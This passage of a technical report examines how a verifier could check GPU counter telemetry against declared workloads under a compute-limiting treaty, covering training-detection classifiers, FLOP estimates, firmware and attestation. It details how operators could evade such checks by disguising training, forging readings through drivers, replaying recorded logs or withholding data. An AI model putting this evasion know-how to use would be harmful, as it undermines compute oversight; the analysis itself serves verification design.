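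The case of skipped kernels is the closest to a false trace. The counters normally showed eight separate kernels for a small image-recognition network. Under attack, the markers still appeared but the second kernel was missing. A trace that listed a kernel that never ran would conflict with the counter readings in much the same way.

Almusaddar and colleagues attribute the highest false-alarm rates to kernels that finished too quickly, some of which gave fewer than 20 readings, too few to compare. DCGM would make the problem much worse because it gives at most ten readings per second. The 0.6-second training step in the earlier example would get about six readings in total for all its kernels, so a verifier using DCGM would have to compare whole steps, and probably many repetitions of them.

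The researchers also measured how other programs on the same GPU affected the readings, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. A neural network running alone scored 0.98. The score fell to 0.95 when more copies of the same network ran alongside it, and to 0.90 when a different, simpler program did. This was unwanted noise for the researchers, but a verifier could treat it as evidence of an undeclared program. However, a threshold loose enough to tolerate ordinary variation might miss a drop this small.

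An operator under inspection would have more power than the attackers in these tests. An honest program owner inserted the markers, and Almusaddar and colleagues assumed that nobody could tamper with the counters. A dishonest operator could place the markers wherever they would support a false trace. Even with an honest operator, a false-alarm rate of 4 percent would give a verifier 400 false alarms for every 10,000 runs.

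Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version that makes the comparison in new circuits on the chip, with an average slowdown of 4.6 percent. They considered new hardware necessary because current counters sample slowly, can't all run at once, and often stay disabled to avoid leaking information about other users' programs.

### Recognizing training without a declaration

Rahman and Tajdari asked the simpler question of whether a GPU was training at all. They read nine values through NVML once per second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. These readings are available on nearly every recent NVIDIA GPU, and collecting them doesn't slow it down. They include neither tensor activity nor NVLink traffic, the two counters that would be most useful for checking a trace.

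The data came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell-generation data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers had tried to disguise 421 of the training runs. Their classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It used 166 features of each short window of readings, such as average power and how regularly the load rose and fell.

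With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else. At that rate, a GPU that served customers all day would trigger about 88 false alarms in its 2,880 windows, and 10,000 such GPUs would trigger about 880,000. A verifier can raise the alarm threshold but would then miss more training. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would help little if the classifier keeps making the same mistake on the same program.

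The classifier needs patterns over time because training and other work can have totals too similar to tell apart. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated the FLOP per byte moved to or from memory, a ratio that a verifier could estimate from tensor and DRAM activity. The ratio fell within the range for training in 101 configurations (35 percent). Some prefill matched training almost exactly, while decode moved far more data per FLOP. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so 35 percent doesn't estimate how often ordinary serving resembles training. The results support the calculation that forward-only work can produce the same totals as training, and that a false declaration of decode is easier to refute than one of prefill.

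The method transferred well to unfamiliar hardware if the training data were varied. A classifier trained on eight GPU models was at least 99 percent accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need examples from many kinds of data-centre GPU, but might not need to train a new classifier for each new one.

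Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier, over five rounds and 20 families of disguise. When they left one family out of the training data, the classifier detected that family 92 percent of the time on average. Detection fell below 90 percent for five families. The worst results, 43 to 87 percent, came from disguises they designed with knowledge of the classifier. The 43 percent figure comes from only three variants of one disguise.

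Detecting 43 percent of windows might be enough to expose a training run that lasts for weeks, because the classifier would flag honest work far less often. That depends on the missed windows being scattered across many runs. If the classifier missed almost every window in some runs, watching those runs for longer wouldn't help.

Training on several GPUs at once was the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6 percent on servers with up to eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari partly attribute this to distinctive NVLink traffic. None of their nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have picked up the traffic's indirect effects, perhaps on power or utilization.

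All these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that ensuring this would require a protected read path, signed transmission and verified monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp object that if the operator can manipulate the readings, even a better classifier will not detect the manipulation.

### When the operator knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari treat an evader with full knowledge of the classifier as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing it. Under an agreement between rival states, evaders would normally have this knowledge without stealing anything. Each side would want to inspect the classifier before accepting its results, because a secret one could contain rules that favoured whoever built it. Every operator would then know how it worked.

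In that case even 43 percent may be too optimistic. The evaders in the fifth round had studied the classifier from the fourth, and some of their disguises reduced its detection rate to 6 percent. The range of 43 to 87 percent comes from a later version that the evaders hadn't seen, which Rahman and Tajdari had retrained on other disguises from the fifth round. Once the training data included a particular disguise, detection of it returned to 100 percent.

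The result therefore depends on whether the operator or the verifier adapts last. If the verifier publishes an improved classifier, the operator can study that too. But the verifier can keep the old readings and run each new classifier on them, so a disguise has to work against every future version for as long as the agreement lasts. The verifier could also publish the classifier but keep secret which GPUs and hours it will examine. This would deter an operator who trains only occasionally, but it wouldn't expose a disguise that always works.

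Rahman and Tajdari argue that evasion remains too expensive for the largest training runs, because the best disguises mix a little training with a lot of other work. Whether this holds depends on which limit is enforced. If 10,000 H100s each spent a tenth of their time training, they could reach the draft treaty's limit in 23 days, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the repealed US order. Cost is also a weaker deterrent for a government that wants a military advantage than for a company that must make a profit.

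If the operator has declared a trace, disguised training would have to resemble the specific work in that trace, which is harder than looking unlike training. Kimpson makes this argument for checks based on supply current. The argument is weaker if the operator writes the trace after seeing the readings.

### Estimating how much arithmetic a job did

An agreement that limits training by FLOP needs an estimate of the amount of work as well as its type. In 2026 a researcher tried to estimate the FLOP of training runs on a workstation with two V100s joined by NVLink, without looking at the code. The estimate started from the energy the GPUs used and subtracted the energy spent on other things:

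FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − a × memory traffic − b × NVLink traffic − c × running time) / e

a and b are the energy needed to move a terabyte over each route, c is a fixed overhead in watts, and e is the energy per FLOP. The researcher measured power with nvidia-smi and took NVLink traffic and DRAM activity from DCGM, then multiplied the DRAM activity by the V100's peak memory bandwidth to get the DRAM traffic.

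The test jobs were language models in 88 configurations, all of which kept the GPUs at least 80 percent busy. The researcher ran each configuration ten times, then fitted the formula's constants on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating the fit and test with 200 random splits. The true FLOP count came from a PyTorch tool that calculates it from matrix dimensions, so it left out padding.

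| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, DRAM activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and DRAM activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

An earlier version of the formula had a mean error of 4.5 percent when tested on 21 training jobs on a small single-board computer. The errors appear to grow on larger hardware, although the two tests also differed in other ways, including the number format.

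The researcher then tested the same estimators, without refitting them, on training jobs altered to mislead them. The strongest alterations raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on ordinary jobs, was the easiest to mislead. The software that detected when jobs started and stopped also mistook one run for four separate ones. That mistake matters if a rule limits the size of each run, but much less if the verifier adds up all the work on a cluster. One person played both the verifier and the evader, so a separate team playing the evader might have found worse weaknesses or taken longer to find these.

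If an estimate can be 41 percent too low, an operator could do 1.7 times the permitted work before the estimate reached the limit. A treaty could allow for this by setting a lower threshold for inspection. The errors are a bigger problem when checking a whole cluster's work against its trace. At an average tensor activity of 0.3, 10,000 H100s can do about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a 10 percent error is more than nine times the draft treaty's limit. An operator could also choose jobs whose estimates were all wrong in the same direction.

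### Why the extra counters didn't help

The formula worked better without DRAM activity and NVLink traffic, which is surprising because training produces a lot of both. One likely reason is that power already contains much of the same information. Across 75,703 jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* gives a correlation of 0.83 between a job's average power and its SM activity, and 0.72 between power and DRAM activity. If memory traffic mostly rises and falls with power, including both in a formula adds little information.

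The test jobs were also very similar. They all trained the same type of model in 16-bit arithmetic on busy GPUs, so power alone was a good guide to FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation varied widely between number formats, so power would be much less reliable across a mixture of them. With such similar jobs, the estimate of the energy used by memory traffic could easily be wrong, and subtracting a wrong amount from every job would make the FLOP estimates worse.

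The scoring may have contributed. The earlier version fitted its constants by minimizing squared errors, which gives the largest jobs the most weight. If the V100 version did the same, an extra input could improve the fit for large jobs while increasing the median percentage error, which counts every job equally.

The estimators never used tensor activity, the most direct measure of matrix arithmetic, although DCGM can record it on a V100, so the experiment gives little reason to doubt counters in general. It suggests that DRAM activity and NVLink traffic add little to estimates of a job's size when all the jobs are known to be training. A verifier checking a trace would use these readings to tell one kind of work from another, as in the earlier example, where NVLink traffic distinguished single-GPU serving from eight-GPU training.

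### How much honest workloads vary

These experiments used at most a few hundred kinds of program, which their authors chose and ran themselves. Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test serving many users at once, which is probably the workload a verifier would see declared most often. Perlmutter's DCGM records give a better idea of how varied honest work can be, because they cover every job that ran on the machine's A100s in March 2025 except those the researchers removed. Most of that work was scientific, so the records aren't a guide to how AI services behave.

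Only 28 percent of the jobs used the tensor cores noticeably, and most of those also used the pipeline for 64-bit numbers. Jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs kept their GPUs busiest, but even those GPUs were less than half busy on average. Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, limited about 80 percent of jobs. A verifier who treated low or irregular activity as suspicious would accuse a large share of honest users.

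Work was often uneven across GPUs too. The researchers scored this by comparing the average GPU in a job with the busiest one. A score of 0 means that all were equally busy, and in a four-GPU job a score of 0.75 means that only one worked. For jobs that used only the tensor cores, the median score was 0.56, so in the median job the average GPU was 44 percent as busy as the busiest. In 12 percent of the four-GPU jobs, three GPUs did nothing. Perlmutter assigns GPUs to users in groups of four, so a user who needed one received all four. A declaration based on the scheduler's records would list the job as running on four GPUs, and the counters would appear to contradict it.

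Activity also varied over time. Average utilization was typically about 60 percent of its peak for jobs that used only the tensor cores, and about 11 percent for jobs limited by arithmetic. The lower figure suggests long quiet periods between bursts. This variation is a serious problem for a classifier that must recognize honest work. It is less of a problem for a trace check, because an accurate trace lists the bursts and gaps, and the verifier only has to explain the remaining difference.

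Checking a trace would still be harder than analysing these records. The researchers matched readings to jobs by time and machine, much as a verifier would match them to a trace, but the scheduler recorded only when each job ran and on which machines. They also removed jobs that lasted less than three minutes, were submitted by staff, or kept the GPUs less than 1 percent busy. A verifier couldn't ignore any of these, because an operator might use them to hide work.

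Finally, they discarded physically impossible readings, such as utilization above 100 percent, which they suspected came from counters overflowing. These made up less than 0.0001 percent of the records. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each read once per second, could still produce hundreds of them a day without any tampering, so a single impossible value would be weak evidence that someone had altered the log.

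## Where a counter reading can be changed before it is logged

The experiments above relied on genuine readings. In an inspection, a reading passes through several layers of hardware and software before the verifier sees it, and the inspected party may control most of them. The table lists the steps of this path in order for an NVIDIA GPU, and its last column gives the nearest record that could contradict a false value introduced at each step.

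| Step | Who controls it | What protects it | Nearest record that could contradict a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circuit | The chip maker | Its place inside the chip | The GPU's other readings |
| GPU firmware | The chip maker writes it, and the server's administrator installs it | Signature checks when the GPU starts | Other GPUs' readings |
| Operating-system driver | The server's administrator | Operating-system permissions | Other servers' readings, and meters outside the server |
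| NVML or DCGM | The server's administrator | Operating-system permissions | Readings that a different tool takes |
| Monitoring agent, the program that collects readings and sends them on | Whoever runs it | Operating-system permissions | Samples that DCGM still holds |
| Stored log | Whoever runs the storage | Copies that other people hold | Those copies, and the chip's running totals |

A false value introduced low on the path reaches every tool above it. An altered driver could give NVML, DCGM and NVIDIA's profilers the same wrong number, so a verifier who compared the tools would find no discrepancy. Comparing them exposes only changes made near the top, such as an edit to one agent's log.

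### What the GPU's own firmware does

Firmware is software that runs on a device's built-in processors. NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation (2018) have included one such processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in NVIDIA's Linux driver manual, the GSP initializes and manages the GPU, which the driver traditionally did on the server's CPU. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA as saying that its driver now has one portion on the CPU and another on the GSP. The two portions communicate through message queues, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*.

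The firmware files sit on the server's disk, where an administrator could replace them. The protection is a series of checks when the GPU starts. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which an NVIDIA engineer wrote in 2026, describes the sequence on Hopper and Blackwell chips:

1. A security processor on the GPU starts from code in read-only memory, independently of the server's CPU.
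2. The driver tells it where to find a small firmware program, and supplies that program's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), a signature and a public key for checking the signature.
3. The security processor checks the signature and starts the program.
4. That program checks the GSP firmware and starts it.

The driver delivers the firmware but doesn't control whether the chip accepts it. Because the public key arrives in the same message as the signature, the chip must also be able to recognize the key as NVIDIA's. The document doesn't describe that step, so a verifier should ask NVIDIA about it. Older chips such as the A100 go through more stages. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes a similar chain for these chips, which also begins with code in read-only memory.

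These checks show that NVIDIA produced the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. The GPU runs them for its own use, so a verifier elsewhere doesn't learn the result unless the chip sends a signed statement through attestation. The firmware version doesn't fully describe the GPU's configuration, because settings accessible through the security processor, such as confidential-computing mode and the NVLink configuration, can change without a firmware update.

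Some GPUs can run without the GSP firmware. NVIDIA's manual documents a driver setting that turns it off, and nvidia-smi then shows "N/A" instead of a firmware version. The verifier also receives that output through the server's software. Hopper seems to be the last generation with this option, because NVIDIA supports Blackwell and later chips only with its open-source driver modules and describes turning off the firmware as a mode of the older, proprietary modules.

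If the driver is open source, the verifier can check what the published code does with a reading. But an operator can also install a modified version, so the verifier needs evidence of which version is running.

### What "firmware-level" means

People who call a counter reading "firmware-level" evidence may mean that the chip counted the value in hardware, that signed firmware handled it, or that the value was signed when it reached the verifier. These properties protect against different kinds of tampering.

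Counting in hardware protects against false labels, but it doesn't prevent anyone from changing the number after the circuit has produced it.

A counter reading is firmware-level in the strict sense if the chip maker's signed firmware, running on the GPU's own processors, collected or passed on the value before any software on the server received it. The firmware protects the value only while it is on the GPU, so software on the server can still change it before it is logged.

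If the chip signs each reading with a key that never leaves the chip, the verifier can identify which chip produced the number and detect later changes to it, even if the operator controls every program in between. A GPU that runs signed firmware does not necessarily sign its readings, because the firmware's signature is for checking who wrote the firmware.

Ordinary DCGM and NVML readings come from hardware counts but arrive unsigned. It is less clear whether signed firmware handles every count. NVIDIA's manual describes the GSP's work only in general terms and doesn't list the counters that pass through it, so a verifier would need NVIDIA to confirm which ones do for each chip and driver version.

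The activity fractions that most monitoring systems record would not be firmware-level even if all the counts were. With GPM, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the NVML library calculates these fractions on the server. A tensor activity of 0.5 therefore comes from a division on the server's CPU, in software that the administrator controls.

### How strong the published evidence of tampering is

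*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that a privileged host (a server whose administrator has full control of it) can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's on-device counters. It adds that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging. The paper cites no source for the claim about counters and doesn't test it. Its experiments measured how long a T4 and an H100 took to complete test computations. The paper gives the claim as its reason for looking for evidence that doesn't rely on counters.

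NVIDIA's documentation supports much of the claim that an administrator can change a counter reading before it is logged. A reboot resets the running totals, and an administrator can suppress activity readings by pausing DCGM. An administrator can also forge the number that the verifier receives, since everything from the driver upwards is ordinary software on the administrator's machine. The claim is therefore well supported for reported readings, but none of this shows that an administrator can make the counting circuit itself hold a false value. This distinction makes little practical difference for an operator's unsigned log, because the verifier sees only the reported reading.

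Monfared and colleagues also describe four situations that differ in what the verifier can trust:

| Server | GPU | What the paper expects |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | No trusted telemetry, because the two may collude |
| Contains a protected area that the administrator can't alter | Untrusted | The server can record measurements reliably, but the GPU may still misbehave |
| Protected by confidential computing | Protected by confidential computing | Some protection for telemetry, but no guarantee that the accounting of work is correct |
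| Trusted | Untrusted | Coarse evidence from tests that the server runs on the GPU |

A cloud provider checking a tenant is usually in a better position than in any of these cases, because it runs the server and has no particular reason to distrust its own GPUs. A treaty inspector facing a hostile operator is in the first case unless some part of the machine can prove what it is running.

### What a tenant can alter

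Counter readings are much harder to falsify than traces when the inspected party is a tenant on a machine that the provider manages. The tenant's program writes the trace, so the tenant can change it freely. The provider runs the operating system, the driver and the monitoring software, so the tenant can influence the readings only by running different work.

NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that the Linux driver has also blocked ordinary users from the counters by default since version 418.43. NVIDIA introduced the restriction after researchers demonstrated practical side-channel attacks, in which one program uses shared GPU hardware to spy on another. Recent drivers let an administrator grant access to chosen users. An inspector could then use the counters without full control of the server, but the access covers every GPU the inspector can already use and can't be limited to one of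 them. The restriction is meant to protect users from one another and doesn't protect a verifier from the administrator.

A tenant has more control if the provider rents out a whole virtual machine and gives the tenant administrator rights inside it. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* instructs customers to install DCGM themselves and run it as a privileged service, from which Google's monitoring agent collects the readings. This makes sense for customers who want to see how their own programs perform, but in verification it would give the party being checked control of the monitoring software.

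In Rahman and Tajdari's cloud scenario, the tenant doesn't control the host's operating system. That doesn't by itself guarantee genuine readings. The provider also has to collect them without going through the tenant's virtual machine, which may give it fewer readings, as on AMD's divided GPUs.

### What an operator can alter

An operator under outside inspection has administrator rights on every server and can replace any software above the firmware. The trace is a text file on the operator's disk, and an unsigned counter log is usually another file or a database on the same disk, so the operator can edit both. Hardware counters have a large advantage over framework logs for a tenant, but that advantage may almost disappear here.

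A verifier that installed its own monitoring program would still depend on software the operator controls. DCGM sits on top of the driver and NVML, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*. A process called the host engine usually runs DCGM, and NVIDIA's *Core Services* explains that this process holds the collection schedule and recent samples for all the programs that connect to it. The verifier's program would get its readings from the operator's host engine. A program that bypassed DCGM and called NVML directly would still depend on the operator's driver.

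DCGM also has a legitimate feature for inserting chosen values, which administrators use to test their alarms. In the example in NVIDIA's *Error Injection*, DCGM reports memory errors that never happened, which shows that a value in DCGM may not have come from the hardware. The example covers only error counts, so it doesn't show that anyone can forge tensor activity this way.

Rahman and Tajdari describe three protections that a verifier would need before relying on an operator's counter readings. The monitor would have to read the counters from a source that the operator can't alter, to prevent forged values. The chip would have to sign the readings with a key held in hardware, so that nobody could replace them with readings from a permitted job. The server would also have to prove that it was running the approved monitoring software, because an operator might otherwise install a version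 that labelled everything as inference. With only one or two of these protections, the operator could still deceive the verifier.

The verifier can make later editing harder without new hardware by requiring the operator to send each reading within a minute of taking it. The operator then can't wait until the end of the month, compare the log with the trace and edit both to match. Requiring the trace promptly as well would stop the operator from choosing a batch size to fit the readings. Prompt reporting doesn't stop an operator whose software produces false readings as it runs.

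### How false readings have to fit together

A counter log contains many related numbers, so changing one can make it contradict the others. To make an hour of training on the 3-billion-parameter model look like decode with batches of 32, an operator would have to lower tensor activity from 0.5 to less than 0.1, raise DRAM activity from about 0.06 to about 0.8, cut NVLink traffic from 17.5 GB per second to almost nothing, and change the power readings to match.

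Some relationships between counters hold whatever the GPU is doing. In monitoring data from H100s at Aachen, Wassermann and colleagues found that neither occupancy nor tensor activity ever exceeded SM activity. A log with a tensor activity of 0.5 and an SM activity of 0.3 would need an explanation. However, tensor activity sometimes exceeded graphics-engine activity, because of the clock-speed effect described earlier. It is safer to derive the rules from records of known work, because a verifier who enforced every plausible rule would accuse honest operators.

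The correlation of 0.95 between power and SM activity gives a looser check. SM activity accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in power, so an operator who changed the activity readings would visibly weaken the correlation unless they also changed the power readings.

A verifier can check logged readings against a GPU's running totals. Suppose a GPU drew 600 watts during an hour of undeclared work, but the operator's log shows 100 watts. The chip's energy total would then exceed the logged energy by half a kilowatt-hour. The verifier could find the difference weeks later, unless someone had reset the total by reloading the driver. But the total reaches the verifier through the same driver as the other readings, so it could be changed there too. An inspector might avoid the operator's software by starting the server from the inspector's own disk, but restarting the server would reset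 the activity totals that the inspector came to read.

Comparing GPUs is useful because data sent by one should arrive at another, and NVIDIA reports the two directions separately. If a prefill GPU sends 6.4 GB of cached context to a decode GPU and the operator deletes the transfer only from the sender's log, the receiver's log still shows 6.4 GB arriving with no recorded source.

Comparing the sent and received totals is less effective when traffic is balanced. In the eight-GPU training example, each GPU sends and receives 17.5 GB per second, or 140 GB per second in each direction for the whole group. If the operator deletes all the traffic from one GPU's log, the sent and received totals for the other seven still agree, at 122.5 GB per second each. In a real ring of seven GPUs training at the same speed, each would send about 17.1 GB per second, so the remaining readings would be only 2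 percent too high.

The comparison can also fail when nobody has tampered with the readings. Some NVLink switches can copy one GPU's data to several others, or add up data from several GPUs on the way. If a switch copies 1 GB to seven GPUs, their logs show a total of 7 GB received, while the sender's log shows 1 GB sent. The verifier therefore has to know which communication method the software used.

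All these checks work best against someone who controls only part of the system, such as an intruder on one server or an employee who edits one GPU's log. On H100 systems, NVLink normally stays within a server, where one driver handles all eight GPUs and could make the readings at both ends of each transfer agree. The newer 72-GPU systems extend NVLink across many servers, so a false value on one server would conflict with records on the others. But an operator who runs all the servers can change those records too.

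### Missing readings

An operator can withhold readings instead of inventing them. A gap is ambiguous evidence because engineers sometimes have good reason to pause DCGM's collection, and faults in NVIDIA's software also cause blanks. For example, NVIDIA's *DCGM Release Notes* describe a fault in NVML that left memory temperature blank with one series of drivers.

A gap in the readings should still count against the declaration, since work could have run during it. At their peak 16-bit rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, or 0.3 percent of a year. If an agreement excused gaps for 1 percent of the year, those chips could run about three times the limit during them.

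The simplest rule is to count every blank GPU-hour as training at full speed. This avoids arguments about the operator's intentions and gives the operator a reason to keep monitoring running. It would be harsh on an honest operator with unreliable software, so the verifier could count less training where other records cover the gap. Pausing DCGM blanks only its profiling readings, so power readings and the energy total should continue. If the energy total rose by 0.1 kilowatt-hours in a blank hour, the GPU averaged only 100 watts and can't have done much training, whereas a rise of 0.6 kilowatt-hours means it was working hard.

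A blank that coincides with a reset of the totals is more serious, because the verifier loses both records. An ordinary driver update can look the same, so the verifier could require operators to announce updates in advance and limit how long they may take. It should also keep blanks separate from zeros in its own database, because a zero means the GPU was reported idle, while a blank means its activity is unknown.

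### Readings recorded from a permitted run

Consistency checks offer little protection if the operator sends readings from work that really happened. An operator could record the counters during a serving job and later submit them as the readings for an hour of training. The counters would agree with one another, the bytes sent and received would match, and the trace of the serving job would fit the readings because both came from the same run.

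The operator could also calculate false readings from a trace, using the same formulas that let a verifier predict readings. A calculated log might fit the trace too well, though, because real logs contain irregularities such as the H100's clock moving between 1.20 and 1.56 GHz. A verifier could look for a suspicious lack of irregularities, but a recording from a real machine would already contain them.

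Replay is especially useful to an operator whose records are mostly genuine. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 56 hours. If they served customers for the rest of the year, the operator would have about 8,700 hours of genuine serving records from the same machines and would need to reuse less than 1 percent of them to cover the 56 hours.

The verifier can search the log for reused recordings, since honest work should almost never produce identical stretches of readings. One reading per second from 10,000 GPUs, at four bytes per reading, comes to about 1.3 TB a year for each metric, which is small enough to search. The search would be less effective against copies that the operator had altered, and it would miss recordings that appeared in the log only once. To have fresh recordings for every hidden hour, an operator would have to run about as many GPU-hours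 of real serving without declaring them, which would roughly double the compute needed for the hidden training.

The verifier can also check for replayed recordings by choosing a test program and a moment to run it. The resulting load should appear in the log at that moment, and an old recording couldn't contain it. An operator who had been sending recordings could switch to genuine readings during the test, so passing shows only that the read path was returning genuine readings at the time. Frequent tests at unpredictable moments would make switching riskier, but the operator always knows when a test begins because the operator's machines have to run it.

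Rahman and Tajdari propose that the chip sign its readings together with a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so that the verifier can reject old readings. The chip has to sign each reading before the operator's software handles it. A signature added by the monitoring agent would only prove that the agent had sent the reading, and the operator could have given the agent a recorded one.

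## What GPU attestation covers

Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can sign statements about themselves with a key that never leaves the chip, a procedure known as attestation. NVIDIA developed it for customers who rent GPUs and don't want the server's owner to read or change their data. A verifier can use it to identify the chip and the firmware it is running. The signature protects only the statement's contents, so attestation supports a counter check only if the statement includes counter readings.

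### How attestation works

Attestation on the H100 and later GPUs has five steps:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each GPU. It issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can recognize the GPU's signatures.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware and important settings, which means that it calculates hashes of them and stores the results in protected hardware.
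3. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce.
4. The GPU puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host server never have access to the private key. An operator therefore can't copy it by taking control of the server. The nonce stops the operator from submitting a report that the GPU signed before a firmware change.

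The last step works because NVIDIA knows the correct measurements in advance. A counter reading, such as a tensor activity of 0.5, has no reference value because the correct reading depends on the work the GPU did. NVIDIA could still add counters to the report, which already contains some entries without reference values, such as records of security events. The recipient has to interpret those entries, as a verifier would have to interpret a counter total.

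An attestation report describes the GPU at one moment, and NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. After passing, a GPU could either train or serve models, because the same approved firmware runs both. Attestation alone therefore doesn't contradict any declared trace.

### Confidential computing turns the counters off

Under confidential computing, the customer's software, including the GPU driver, runs in a virtual machine whose memory the hardware's owner can't read or alter. The software and the GPU exchange encrypted data. This would help an inspector, because the driver and monitoring software are two of the places where an operator could otherwise change a reading.

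In this mode, however, the H100 disables all its performance counters, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the feature. It does so because someone could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). DCGM's activity readings depend on the same counters, so a verifier would receive a signed report on the firmware but no data on tensor activity. NVIDIA also limits the server's separate management controller to reading anonymous information about the card's health.

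NVIDIA provides a developer mode, CC-DevTools, that turns the counters back on so that customers can find slow code. The attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, and NVIDIA (2025) states in its confidential computing release notes that attestation will then fail. According to the same notes, the driver in full confidential mode refuses work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready, but in developer mode the GPU is already marked as ready. A customer who skipped attestation might therefore not notice that the GPU was in developer mode.

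The standard check rejects developer mode because customers want secrecy, but an inspector who wants the counters on could accept a GPU in that mode. Suppose the inspector approved the contents of the virtual machine, and the operator's jobs ran inside it while only the inspector's software had administrator rights there. The server's owner could then no longer change the readings by replacing the driver. This arrangement uses existing features, although NVIDIA didn't design developer mode for inspections.

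Confidential computing would be awkward for checking training. The August 2025 software allowed only one GPU per protected virtual machine in the standard mode, and a separate mode for eight Hopper GPUs didn't support NVIDIA's developer profilers. NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing on Blackwell to up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink traffic.

The readings would also remain unsigned. The GPU and the driver authenticate their messages with a shared secret key, so the driver could produce a message indistinguishable from one sent by the GPU. A remote verifier would therefore have to trust the virtual machine, which means relying on the CPU maker's attestation as well as NVIDIA's. If the GPU signed the readings with its private key, the verifier wouldn't need to trust the driver.

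The conflict between attestation and counters persists on Blackwell because full confidential mode disables the counters there, as it does on Hopper, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, updated in August 2025. It is unclear whether the same is true of Vera Rubin, the next generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the supported chips and describes protection for a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but the white paper doesn't cover Rubin. The reason for disabling the counters also applies to newer chips, so a verifier should assume that Rubin disables them too until NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

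### Fleet Intelligence combines attestation with telemetry

NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in 2026, is a free monitoring service for owners and tenants of data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a software agent on each server to send telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud. The service also runs attestation daily or on demand to check that each GPU has approved firmware and settings. It supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so Hopper customers get only telemetry.

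The service avoids part of the conflict between attestation and performance counters because it can attest GPUs that aren't in confidential-computing mode, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the agent's setup guide. A Blackwell GPU can therefore attest its firmware while its counters keep running. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists most of the data a trace check needs: tensor activity with separate readings for integer, 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, DRAM activity, occupancy, NVLink traffic in each direction, and total energy.

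NVIDIA describes no step in which the GPU signs this telemetry. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent reads the telemetry from DCGM and NVML on the server, evaluates it and exports it. NVIDIA's *Usage* says that when a customer enrols a server, the agent obtains an access token and stores it there for later exports. The token shows that the sender has valid credentials, which the operator's administrator also controls, but it doesn't show that a tensor reading came from a tensor counter.

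The GPU signs the attestation sent to NVIDIA but not the telemetry, so it could pass its daily attestation while altered software on the server reported false activity. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code, so a verifier can check what the official version does, but GPU attestation doesn't show whether the operator is running that version. The agent reports its version number, but a modified agent could report the official one.

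Since version 1.5, the service has let customers request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an NVIDIA certificate, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. The signature can show that nobody changed the PDF after NVIDIA produced it, but any false data NVIDIA had received from the server would remain in it.

| Set-up | Attestation of GPU firmware | Activity counters | GPU-signed readings |
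|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in ordinary mode with Fleet Intelligence | Not supported | Available | None documented |
| H100 or Blackwell in full confidential mode | Supported | Disabled | None |
| H100 or Blackwell in developer mode | Report shows the mode, and the standard check fails | Available | None documented |
| Blackwell or Vera Rubin in ordinary mode with Fleet Intelligence | Daily or on demand | Available | None documented |

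The last row is the most useful case for a verifier inspecting an operator. The verifier would at least know that the GPU's firmware was NVIDIA's, which makes falsification below the driver less likely. The remaining weak points are the driver, DCGM and the agent, all of which run on the operator's server.

### What a signed counter channel would need

Rahman and Tajdari require a protected read path, a signed channel that rejects old readings, and verified monitoring software. For the read path, they suggest either a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware or a path through firmware that the chip checks at startup.

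To meet the first two requirements, the GPU's firmware could read the running totals itself and sign a small record every minute. The record would need several pieces of information:

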